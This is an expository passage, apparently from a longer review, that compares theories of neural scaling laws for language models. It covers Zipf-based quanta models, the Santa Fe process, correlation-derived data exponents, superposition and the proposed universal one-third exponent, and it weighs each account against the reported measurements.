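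The results are also a reason for caution about fitted exponents. In simulations by Paquette and colleagues, the measured exponents sometimes approached their final values only over an enormous range of sizes, especially near the boundary between two patterns. Researchers could therefore fit a convincing straight line to their data even though its slope would slowly change at larger scales.

### What the spectrum leaves out

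In the solvable models, the power-law form of the loss follows from a power-law spectrum, which is either assumed or measured. This is progress because researchers can measure the spectrum, a property of the data and the starting network, without training networks of many sizes. But it leaves open why the spectrum of text should follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (December 2024) called the manifold theory influential but described the reason for scaling laws as unclear.

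The spectrum alone does not determine the learning curve. Maloney and colleagues trained a network with one layer of random features on artificial data from their model and on images of handwritten sevens and nines, both with 784 inputs per example. The network extended the power-law spectrum for both, but the loss on the artificial data stopped falling once there were more than 784 examples, while the loss on the images kept falling. The network produced many new features in both cases, but they helped to predict the answer only for the images.

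The most serious objection is that real networks learn their features. Maloney and colleagues thought feature learning was probably not essential to scaling laws, because their model produced power laws without it. Bordelon and colleagues tested its effect on ResNets, a type of image network, trained to tell living things from objects. From the features of the untrained network, they measured b ≈ 2.0 and α ≈ 0.15. Their formula predicts that the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.15/3, or 0.05. Networks restricted to their starting features followed this prediction very closely, but the loss fell much faster when the same networks were trained normally.

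A theory that assumes fixed features can explain why a power law appears, but it gives the wrong exponent when a network learns better features. The spectrum of an untrained network therefore cannot forecast the gains from scaling a real one. Measuring the spectrum after training would not solve the problem, because the features keep changing throughout training.

The same three authors tried to repair this later in 2024, in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). In their new model, training also adjusts the features, and those that help with the task grow stronger, which speeds up further learning. Let β be the exponent for training time with fixed features, which is α/b in the formulas above. If β is at least 1, learning the features does not change it. If β is below 1, because the task depends heavily on weak features, it rises to

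2β/(1 + β).

For small β, this is nearly double β. The ResNet task has β ≈ 0.075, so the formula gives about 0.14. This result shows that a theory can include changing features and still predict a power law, and that these features can improve the exponent, not just the starting level of the loss. However, the model is a much simplified network trained on squared error, and its exponent still depends on β, which researchers have to measure for each task.

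## Explanations from the frequency of words and facts

In the kernel models, loss follows a power law because the strengths of the features follow one, and theorists either measure those strengths or assume them. Language has its own power law, Zipf's law for the frequencies of words, which linguists noticed over a century ago. Several theorists have derived scaling from this kind of regularity by assuming that knowledge comes in separate pieces, a few of which help with almost every sentence while most hardly ever do. For example, the fact that a noun often follows "the" helps predict English text many times a page, but the name of Burkina Faso's capital rarely helps. With more data or parameters, a model learns rarer pieces, which lower the loss by smaller amounts.

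Text requires the k-th most common piece with a frequency proportional to k^(−a), where a is the Zipf exponent. For single words, a is close to 1. If the list of pieces is infinite, a must be greater than 1, because otherwise the frequencies would add up to infinity.

### The Santa Fe process

Dębowski found a simple source of this kind in August 2002 while visiting the Santa Fe Institute, and named it after the institute. He described it in full in *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* (2008). The source produces text about an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each settled in advance by a coin flip. The text is a series of statements such as "fact 17: yes". The writer picks facts at random, choosing fact k with probability proportional to k^(−a), but never contradicts an earlier statement. A reader cannot predict the answer the first time a fact comes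 up, but knows it every time after that.

Dębowski wanted to explain Zipf's law itself. He proved, roughly, that a text of length n that repeatedly describes n^β independent facts must contain at least n^β/log n different words. The facts stand for whatever texts describe repeatedly and consistently, such as the unchanging physical world or a shared cultural heritage.

After D statements, the chance that fact k has not yet come up is (1 − p_k)^D, where p_k is its frequency. The expected number of facts the reader knows is therefore

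Σ [1 − (1 − p_k)^D],

which grows as D^(1/a). If a is 2, a hundred times as many statements reveal ten times as many facts.

Dębowski (2011), in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks*, used this sum to calculate how much information two neighbouring stretches of text share. For stretches of n statements, the amount grows as n^(1/a). If a is 2, it approaches 0.81√n bits, so two stretches of 10,000 statements each share about 81 bits. This is Hilberg's power law with β = 1/a, derived from a specific source rather than read off a graph. The power law also holds if the facts change over time, as long as each fact changes no more often than the text mentions it.

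### From unseen facts to a learning curve

A learning curve takes only one more step. Suppose a reader has seen D statements and knows how common each fact is. The next answer costs the reader one bit if the fact is new and nothing if it is not. The average excess loss is therefore the probability that the next fact is new:

excess loss = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D.

This is also the amount by which the number of known facts rises with one more statement. To estimate it, note that fact k has probably come up once D·p_k is greater than 1. The reader then knows roughly the first K facts, where K is proportional to D^(1/a). The remaining facts have a total frequency proportional to

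Σ_{k>K} k^(−a) ≈ K^(−(a−1))/(a − 1),

and substituting D^(1/a) for K gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−(a−1)/a). The data exponent is (a − 1)/a.

If a is 2, the exponent is 1/2 and four times as much data halves the excess. If a is 1.105, the exponent is 0.095, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured. The classical theories could not easily produce such small exponents, but here they arise whenever a is slightly above 1, because rare facts then make up a large share of the facts a text mentions.

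Hutter, then at DeepMind, independently derived the same exponent in February 2021, a year after OpenAI's scaling laws. His learner memorizes the label of every item it sees and fails on all others. He noted that the statistician Anne Chao had used an equivalent model in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.

Hutter also tried other frequency distributions. If m items are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/D. A power law can therefore arise without Zipf's law, but an exponent well below 1 suggests rare items matter a great deal. Random label errors add a floor to the error and a term that shrinks at the classical rate, but they don't change the exponent of the Zipf term. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the same exponential and power-law curves for the share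 of situations a learner has not yet mastered, and notes that neural network theorists found the result independently.

On the first 20,469 words of a book, a power law fitted the learner's error reasonably well, but the error eventually fell faster than the power law because a finite text has a finite vocabulary. Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", although he believed it captured a true reason why loss scales with data. The learner cannot generalize from one item to a similar one. Its memory is unlimited, so the model does not explain the effect of network size.

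### Skills as quanta

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to network size. They called the pieces "quanta", after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum can be a fact or a skill, such as adding two numbers. They conjectured that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that these frequencies of use follow a power law.

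By the same sum as before, a network that has learned the first n quanta has an excess loss proportional to n^(−(a−1)). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is a − 1. For data, suppose a network needs a fixed number τ of examples to learn each quantum. The k-th quantum appears in about D·p_k examples, so the network learns the first n quanta, where n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/a), and the data exponent is again (a − 1)/a. The 2024 theorem on linear regression gives the same two exponents, with the strengths of features in place of the frequencies of facts.

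The two exponents also imply how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. The network should have just enough parameters to store the quanta it can learn from its data, so N should grow as D^(1/a). Since compute is proportional to ND, the best N grows as C^(1/(a+1)). This is C^0.44 for a = 1.25 and approaches C^0.5 as a approaches 1, close to what DeepMind measured in 2022.

To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to decide whether three particular bits out of a hundred contained an odd or even number of ones. Other bits in the input showed which subtask to solve. The k-th subtask appeared with frequency proportional to k^(−1.4). The networks learned most subtasks quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly along a power law.

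The exponents did not quite match the theory. For training length, the formula gives 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of 1/p_k, but this alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues then examined Pythia, a family of openly available language models from the research group EleutherAI. The loss of the six smaller models followed a power law in network size with an exponent of 0.083, but the loss of the seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not. For a few tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as if the model had just acquired the one quantum it needed. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. The theory can account for this if predicting a token usually takes many quanta, but allowing for both sudden and gradual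 improvement makes the theory hard to refute.

To find individual quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and with confidence. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same parts of the network to predict them. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, although the numbers differed.

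If each group is a quantum, the sizes of the groups should follow Zipf's law. The parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a Zipf exponent of 1.083, and the measured exponent was about 1.24. Michaud and colleagues considered this compatible with the theory because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But an uncertainty of 0.2 would allow any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, so the test is very weak. The method also gave 1.1 on their artificial task, where they had set the Zipf exponent to 1.4. The expected value of 1.083 is doubtful too, since 0.083 describes the whole loss and the theory concerns only the excess.

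Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* keeps the quanta but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. It also derives the power law in the quanta's frequencies, which Michaud and colleagues assumed, from a model in which the data form clusters of very different sizes.

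Another doubtful assumption is that the pieces are independent, since a model can hardly learn long division before subtraction. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data built from layers of rules. In a classification task with v symbols, m equally common rules per symbol and L layers, a network learns all the rules after about v·m^L examples, which is 1,250 for 10 symbols, 5 rules per symbol and 3 layers. The learning curve in this task is S-shaped, with no long power law.

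### From Zipf's law to scaling in three steps

These derivations all start from an artificial source. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, first released in December 2025, Dębowski proved a chain of more general theorems, each under different assumptions.

The first step is to derive Heaps' law from Zipf's law. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length. The proof assumes that the text's statistics stay the same throughout and that one appearance of a word raises the chance of another by only a limited amount. The second assumption matters because a word that appears once on a page, such as "walrus", will probably appear there again. Stronger clustering of this kind weakens the theorem's guarantee of how fast new words appear.

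The second link, from vocabulary growth to Hilberg's hypothesis, still requires a version of the Santa Fe process. Each token must refer to a piece of knowledge, each piece must contain at least a fixed amount of information that earlier pieces do not reveal, and the order in which the text mentions the pieces must not depend on their content. Dębowski describes this as a mathematical abstraction, not a literal model of language. The pieces could be the spellings of words rather than facts about the world, since nothing about a walrus determines the letters in its name.

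The last link, from Hilberg's hypothesis to scaling, holds for almost any source of text. (The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues also starts from this hypothesis, but adds an assumption about correlations between tokens.) Dębowski represents the size of a model by the number of bits it can store. If the information in a text contains a term that grows as n^β, then no model can improve with an exponent above 1 − β for data or (1 − β)/β for parameters. With β = 1/a, these limits equal the two exponents from the quantization model, but the theorem does not show that a neural network will come close to them.

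Dębowski writes that nobody seems to have derived the compute law yet. He represents compute by the information in the trained model that its training text does not determine, and calls the justification for this step "more fragile" than the one for parameters. This information is a poor measure of compute, because a training program that makes no random choices adds none of it, however long it runs.

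### Comparing the exponents

The 2016 compression experiments gave a β of about 0.8, or a = 1.25. The table compares the resulting exponents with those from experiments on language models.

| Source | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with β = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole loss | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, excess loss, as published | 0.28 | 0.34 |
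| The same experiments, corrected in 2024 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Dębowski compared the formulas with the results of Kaplan and colleagues and found a considerable difference. The comparison is not entirely fair, because an exponent for the whole loss is smaller than one for the excess. But the corrected exponents for the excess are above 0.20 and 0.25, which are supposed to be upper limits. The most likely reason is that the estimate of β is too large. A compressed file cannot, on average, be smaller than the information in the text, so a compressor that learns slowly can inflate the estimate. If the true β were 0.63 or less, the corrected exponents would be within the limits.

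A second comparison does not depend on β. In the quantization model, the data exponent equals the parameter exponent divided by one plus the parameter exponent, so it must be the smaller of the two. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite order. The fit published in 2022 appeared to match the model much better, since its parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25 and the fitted value was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues noted this agreement cautiously, and Dębowski also cites later experiments as support for the predicted order. The correction to the 2022 fit removed most of this support, because it raised the data exponent to 0.37, slightly above the parameter exponent.

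### Testing word frequencies directly

Zipf's law for words cannot give the exponents by itself. If a is exactly 1, both formulas give exponents of zero, so more data or parameters would not help. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) measured values of 0.935 for WikiText-2, a collection of about two million words from Wikipedia, and 0.944 for OpenWebText2, which has about two billion words from the web.

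Their model predicts the next word from the current one alone. With a vocabulary of d words, a full table of predictions needs d² entries. Enoch and Dohmatob instead gave each word a fixed list of N random numbers, and training adjusted only the way the model turns these numbers into predictions. If N is much smaller than d, the words have to share parameters and the predictions get worse. With plenty of data, the extra error depends on a:

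- If a is greater than 1, the error falls as N^(−(a−1)), as in the quantization model.
- If a equals 1, it is proportional to log(d/N)/log d. With 50,000 words, about half the error remains when N is 224.
- If a is less than 1 and the vocabulary is very large, the error hardly falls until N is a sizeable fraction of d.

The calculated curves closely matched experiments on both collections. This is a good test of the mathematics on real text, but the model sees only one word of context, and the experiments measured how well it fitted its training text, not how well it predicted new text. For a = 1, the theory also gives a logarithmic curve, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that a power law fitted language models much better. The pieces of knowledge behind the scaling laws must therefore include things other than single words, such as phrases, facts or skills, and nobody has a reliable way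 to measure how often those are needed to predict text.

### Whether the earlier mathematics was a prediction

Physicists had connected power laws in data with learning before Dębowski published his process. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, studied how much information the past of a sequence contains about its future. If a learner must learn m unknown parameters, this information grows as (m/2) ln t, and its slope, m/2t, is Amari's excess loss. If the number of parameters is unlimited, the information can grow as a power t^β, and the excess loss then falls as t^(β−1). They saw "hints that language also may fall in this class", but gave no exponent for it.

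Dębowski's work meets two conditions for a prediction. He published the Santa Fe process years before anyone measured a power law for the loss of neural language models, and he derived its properties without using any network's learning curve. But his theorems describe language only if language resembles the Santa Fe process, and the evidence for that was indirect. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, proved that the number of independent facts in a text is at most roughly the number of different word-like strings that the compressor PPM finds in it. In Shakespeare's plays, the number of these strings grows approximately as a power of the length. The number of facts could grow as a power too, but because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it could also grow more slowly.

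The compression experiments imply a data exponent of 0.2 for the excess loss. Someone could have used them to make a numerical forecast in 2016, but nobody seems to have done so. In 2017, Baidu measured an exponent of 0.066 for the whole loss in word prediction, which is compatible with about 0.2 for the excess loss. The forecast would have been much closer than the classical exponents of 1/2 and 1, though it would have been partly an extrapolation from one learner, PPM, to another.

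The earlier mathematics therefore counts as a conditional prediction of the second claim, that loss falls as a power law, but only for an ideal reader and only as training data increases. It gave no reason to expect that a neural network trained by small adjustments would learn facts nearly as efficiently as that reader. The work that applied the idea to neural networks, including Dębowski's own 2023 work, came after the measurements.

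## Is the exponent set by the text or by the network?

Theories based on Zipf's law or on kernels can produce almost any exponent, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured reliably for language models. In 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed two ways to determine the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the exponent for training data from statistics of the text. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that the exponents come from the design of the networks and are the same for nearly any text. If the text sets the exponent, developers can predict how much additional data will lower the loss by measuring the text. If the network sets it, better text can lower the loss but cannot make it fall at a faster rate.

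### From correlations to a learning curve

In a story, the word "dog" makes "barked" more likely a few words later but has almost no effect on a word two pages on. To measure this, Cagnetta and colleagues take every pair of tokens μ and ν in the vocabulary and compare how often they occur n places apart with how often they would do so by chance:

C_μν(n) = P(μ, with ν n places later) − P(μ)P(ν).

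The largest singular value of this table, a standard measure of the strongest pattern in it, gives the strength of the correlation at distance n. The rest of the argument has five steps:

1. The correlation fades with distance as n^(−β).
2. A network trained on D tokens has only a sample of the language. Its estimates of these frequencies have the usual sampling error, proportional to D^(−1/2).
3. The network can detect a correlation only if it is larger than this error. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest context the network can use, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).
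4. By a form of Hilberg's hypothesis, the uncertainty that remains with n tokens of context exceeds the entropy rate by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
5. Substituting the longest usable context for n gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

On this account, more text lowers the loss mainly because it lets the network use words from further back. The argument assumes that the network quickly learns to make good use of any context it can detect. If the loss from poor use of that context shrinks as D^(−δ), the exponent for the whole excess loss is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β).

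The value of δ depends on the network. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, kernel methods and tables of word sequences to learn too slowly, because of the curse of dimensionality. The text therefore sets the exponent only for networks that learn fast enough, and the researchers suggest that many deep architectures do.

### A test on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting does not work for the longer contexts needed to measure γ, so they trained networks and recorded how the loss on a token fell as the number of tokens before it increased.

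For the learning curves, the researchers trained a separate transformer from scratch on each amount of text. Most followed the GPT-2 design and had about 98 million parameters, though some of those for WikiText had up to 600 million. The researchers checked whether larger networks did better, let the networks reread the text many times, and tuned the training settings for the lowest loss, so that the amount of text was the only limit.

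| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the loss at different context lengths | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from correlations between tokens | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, five smallest data sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, longest fit (12 and 8 data sets) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

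With ten times as much text from TinyStories, the usable context grows by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or about 3.7. The excess loss falls by about 35%, since 3.7^(−0.325) is about 0.65. For WikiText, the usable context grows by a factor of about 3.4 and the excess loss falls by about 28%.

A more demanding test used a separate learning curve for each context length n. Predictions from long contexts need more data before they start to improve, so the curves look different. According to the theory, multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) should put them all on one curve. It did so approximately, and the match became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its margin of error.

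LLaMA-style networks trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves matched best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, which would raise the predicted exponent to about 0.25. Their overall loss, however, still agreed with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy.

They also checked the assumption of fast learning. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they looked at networks trained on at least ten times the data needed to detect correlations at that distance. The gap between the loss and its limit shrank faster than D^(−0.185), as the theory requires.

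### How far the formula can be trusted

The agreement is impressive for a formula with no constant fitted to the learning curve, but the error margins are wide for WikiText. The central estimate of γ for that dataset comes from three points, because the loss had settled to its final value only for very short contexts. The correlations in WikiText also follow two power laws, one up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the calculation uses only the first.

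The theory applies when data is the only limit, so it doesn't give the exponent for network size or show how best to divide a compute budget. Even with the most data, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

Whether the same law continues that far is uncertain. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports that the benefit of each extra token of correctly ordered context falls roughly as one over its distance. If the total benefit of context fell in exactly this way, the uncertainty would decline with the logarithm of the context length, not as a power law, but the measurement covers only the part of the benefit that depends on word order. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a power law for context from a reader's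 uncertainty about the grammar. The theoretical curve fits most of the measurements very well, but it nearly levels off at the longest contexts, where the loss of Qwen and Llama models keeps falling.

The formula is also limited as a forecasting tool because someone must train at least one good model on a text to measure γ. Still, the result seems to describe the text rather than the model. Transformers gave similar curves to Mamba, a quite different network design, and to a program that looks up earlier occurrences of the same words.

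The compression experiments of 2016 used no neural network. Their γ of about 0.23, combined with the β for WikiText, gives a data exponent of 0.12, which is within the margin of error of the 2026 prediction. But they predicted letters, mostly in news articles, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The theory describes the excess loss, the part above the entropy rate, but Cagnetta and colleagues measured both γ and the learning curve by fitting straight lines to the whole loss on logarithmic axes. As with Baidu's exponents, each slope equals the true exponent multiplied by the excess's share of the total loss. That share is about the same for both, so the formula can pass the test even if both measured exponents are wrong. If the excess made up half the loss on WikiText, the true data exponent would be 0.28 instead of the measured 0.14.

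### More features than dimensions

The rival account began with network size. Inside a transformer, each token is represented by a list of m numbers, where m is the width of the network, usually a few thousand at most. The network has to represent far more than m things, since the vocabulary alone may have 50,000 entries. We can picture each word or concept, which researchers call a feature, as a direction in m-dimensional space. Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, though the features interfere slightly with one another.

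Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the effect of superposition in a small artificial network in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. The input was a list of up to 10,240 features, most of them switched off at any one time. The network had to compress the list into m numbers and then reconstruct it. They controlled how many features the network stored by making training either shrink the weights or push them towards a fixed size.

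When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss was the total frequency of the rest. The loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. For frequencies with a Zipf exponent a above 1, the loss exponent was a − 1, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues.

When superposition was strong, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the interference. The loss was proportional to 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. The loss exponent changed, to about 2(a − 1), only when the frequencies followed a power law with an exponent a above 1.5, which makes rare features very rare. For token frequencies in real text, a is close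 to 1.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the layer that produces the predictions, the squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. DeepMind's models gave a similar exponent of about 0.88, which follows from their corrected parameter exponent of 0.35 and a parameter count that grows as m^2.52.

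This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because wider models are usually also deeper, and depth could account for part of the gain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the overlaps support one interpretation of the final layer but do not show what causes the loss to fall across the whole network. Limited width also does not guarantee a fixed exponent. In Enoch and Dohmatob's model, words share a limited number of dimensions too, but the effect of width depends strongly on Zipf's law.

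### Depth and training time

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) turned to the number of layers, ℓ, in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They considered three ways a network might use its layers. Later layers might build more abstract ideas out of simpler ones, the layers might together follow a smooth path in small steps, or each layer might make a similar, imperfect correction, so that the errors partly cancel.

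In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 99.6% of tokens changed by similar small amounts in all the middle layers. In deeper models, each layer changed them less. Successive changes were only weakly related, which is evidence against the tokens following a smooth path through the layers. The researchers concluded that most layers work like repeated measurements of the same quantity. The average squared error of ℓ independent measurements shrinks as 1/ℓ, so the loss due to limited depth should too. When they fitted separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 of DeepMind's models, the exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data.

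Training time is where the group's theory competes directly with the one based on text. The argument, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, concerns the softmax, the formula that turns a network's scores for all possible tokens into probabilities:

q_i = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j),

where y_i is the score of token i. To give one token a probability close to 1, the network needs a large gap between its score and the others. Suppose that it already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to multiply all the scores by a growing factor s. It is then unsure only when the two best candidates are nearly tied, with a difference of less than about 1/s before the multiplication. If such near ties are neither absent nor unusually common, their share is proportional to 1/s, and so is the excess loss.

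Training changes s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. The slope of 1/s has size 1/s², which gives

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and the excess loss ∝ t^(−1/3).

Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The calculation doesn't use the text's frequencies or correlations, and assumes only that the text makes some predictions nearly certain and leaves others uncertain. If a network is trained on its text once with similar settings throughout, the sum of the learning rates is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent would also be about 1/3.

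Liu and colleagues tracked the loss of Pythia models during training and, after subtracting a fitted constant, found exponents close to 1/3. They argue that the exponent of 0.095 in the 2020 scaling laws was so low because Kaplan and colleagues did not allow for the entropy rate. The exponents fitted to DeepMind's models, 0.28 as published and 0.37 after correction, lie on either side of 1/3.

But the proposed mechanism did not fit the measurements as well as the exponent did. The scores in the final layer grew at about the expected rate early in training and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (September 2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore instead placed the bottleneck in attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. Attention also relies on softmax, and the scores of some attention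 units did keep growing, with an exponent near 1/3. They proved that a softmax in the middle of a network can cause the same slow decline in loss as one at the end. This repairs the theory, but the search for the right softmax came after the final-layer scores had failed to match the original explanation.

### The claim of fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined the three laws in June 2026:

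L = L₀ + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3),

where L₀ is the entropy rate and τ is training time. They argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that text and design affect only the coefficients c. On this view, theorists should stop trying to explain the exponents and find out what determines the coefficients.

The formula also implies how to size a model. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion, and the part of the loss due to model size then falls as N^(−1/3). The data exponent is also 1/3, so N and the amount of data D should both grow as C^0.5, where C is compute. DeepMind had reached the same advice by measurement in 2022, four years before this derivation. With this scaling, the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6), so a hundred times as much compute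 leaves 46% of it, close to the 44% from the corrected fit to DeepMind's results.

The calculated best width for DeepMind's models is about 64 times the number of layers. Any ratio of width to layers from 20 to 180 raises the excess by less than 5%, which fits the observation by Kaplan and colleagues that a network's shape has little effect on its loss.

| What grows | Fixed exponent | Proposed cause | Exponents fitted freely |
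|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | Interference between features | 0.91 and 0.98 |
| Depth | 1 | Similar layers averaging out errors | 1.2 |
| Training time | 1/3 | Softmax learning near-certain predictions | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Training tokens, read once | 1/3 | The same, since time grows with tokens | 0.30 |

For most of their graphs, Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. A good fit then shows that those exponents are consistent with the data, but other values might be too. They also left out models with too little training, for which the formula should not hold. They describe universality as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

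### Power laws from random walks

In January 2026, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov at Meta tested whether a power law in the loss requires a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, they drew 8,192 points and connected about 53,000 random pairs of them. They then generated random walks, where each step goes to one of the current point's roughly 13 neighbours with equal probability. A small transformer predicts the next point from the walk so far. Neither the number of connections per point nor the walk follows a power law, and correlations between steps fade exponentially as the steps get further apart.

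The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential fits had about 7 times the squared error of power-law fits for the parameter curves, and about 24 times for the data curves. The results were similar when the connections themselves followed a power law.

A power law in the loss therefore does not show that the data contain one. But the experiment does not refute the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. The walker's next step depends only on its current position, so the usable context is a single token from the start. The network only has to learn a table of probabilities, which their theory covers only by assuming that it happens fast. Estimating the table by counting steps gives the classical rate of 1/D, an exponent of 1, once there is plenty of data. The transformer's exponent of 0.75 is lower, so the way the network learns has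 some effect.

The result is also hard to reconcile with a fixed data exponent of 1/3, although the softmax argument may not apply to a walk in which no next step is nearly certain.

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained small transformers on simplified versions of English. The simplest kept only the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens. Others came from one- or two-layer transformers trained on web text. The table compares runs with the same training settings.

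| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on pairs of tokens | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| From a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| From a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Every row used the same network and training method, so the changes come from the text. The parameter exponent falls by half from pairs of tokens to real text, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed value for all data. But most of that fall happens at the first step, and the differences between the last two rows are well within the spread of the individual fits.

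The training method also affects the exponent. When the researchers used longer contexts, larger batches, and the standard rules for starting weights and learning rates, real text gave a parameter exponent of 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.51. They also fitted DeepMind's results separately for each network size and found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. The single value near 1/3 may partly result from fitting all the sizes with one formula.

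### Where the accounts collide

Separating data from training time resolves some of the disagreement. Cagnetta and colleagues let networks reread a limited text until further training no longer helped, whereas the softmax law describes networks that could still improve with more training. Liu and Gore conclude that ordinary pretraining is limited by training steps rather than text, and that rereading old text could replace some new text. Both accounts could be right, the first when text is limited and the second when training steps are.

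But the two rates can't both hold for the same text at every scale. A network that reads D tokens once should not predict new text better than the best network that could be trained on those tokens with unlimited rereading. If the best network's excess loss falls only as D^(−0.185), the excess loss after a single reading can't keep falling as D^(−1/3), because it would eventually drop below the best network's.

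Liu and Gore suggest that the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 belong to an early stage of training, when a network's predictions are still vague, and that the exponent later becomes 1/3. This does not fit the experiments well, since Cagnetta and colleagues had tuned their networks for the lowest loss after many passes over the text. "Early" would have to refer to the small amount of text, but the theory based on text gives no reason to expect a steeper curve as the text grows.

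The entropy rate offers a simpler explanation. The measured slopes of 0.141 and 0.185 would correspond to a true exponent of 1/3 if the excess over the entropy rate made up about 42% of the loss on WikiText and 56% on TinyStories. Neither share is implausible. A positive entropy rate would also make the slope shrink as the loss approaches it, and the measured exponent for TinyStories dropped from about 0.186 to 0.162 when the fit included larger data sets. But the networks' limited context could also have caused this drop.

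For the same reason, the difference between the two collections is only weak evidence that the text affects the exponent. The exponents measured on the five smallest data sets do not overlap, but different entropy rates could produce that difference even if the exponents for the excess were equal.

An artificial language would avoid this problem, because its designer can calculate the entropy rate exactly. Cagnetta and colleagues mention earlier work on artificial languages in which γ and β can be varied independently. A researcher could build two such languages, both with many near-certain next tokens, but with γ/(2β) set to 0.15 in one and 0.6 in the other. The researcher could then train the same transformer on increasing amounts of text from each language, once with a single pass through the text and once with as many passes as help.

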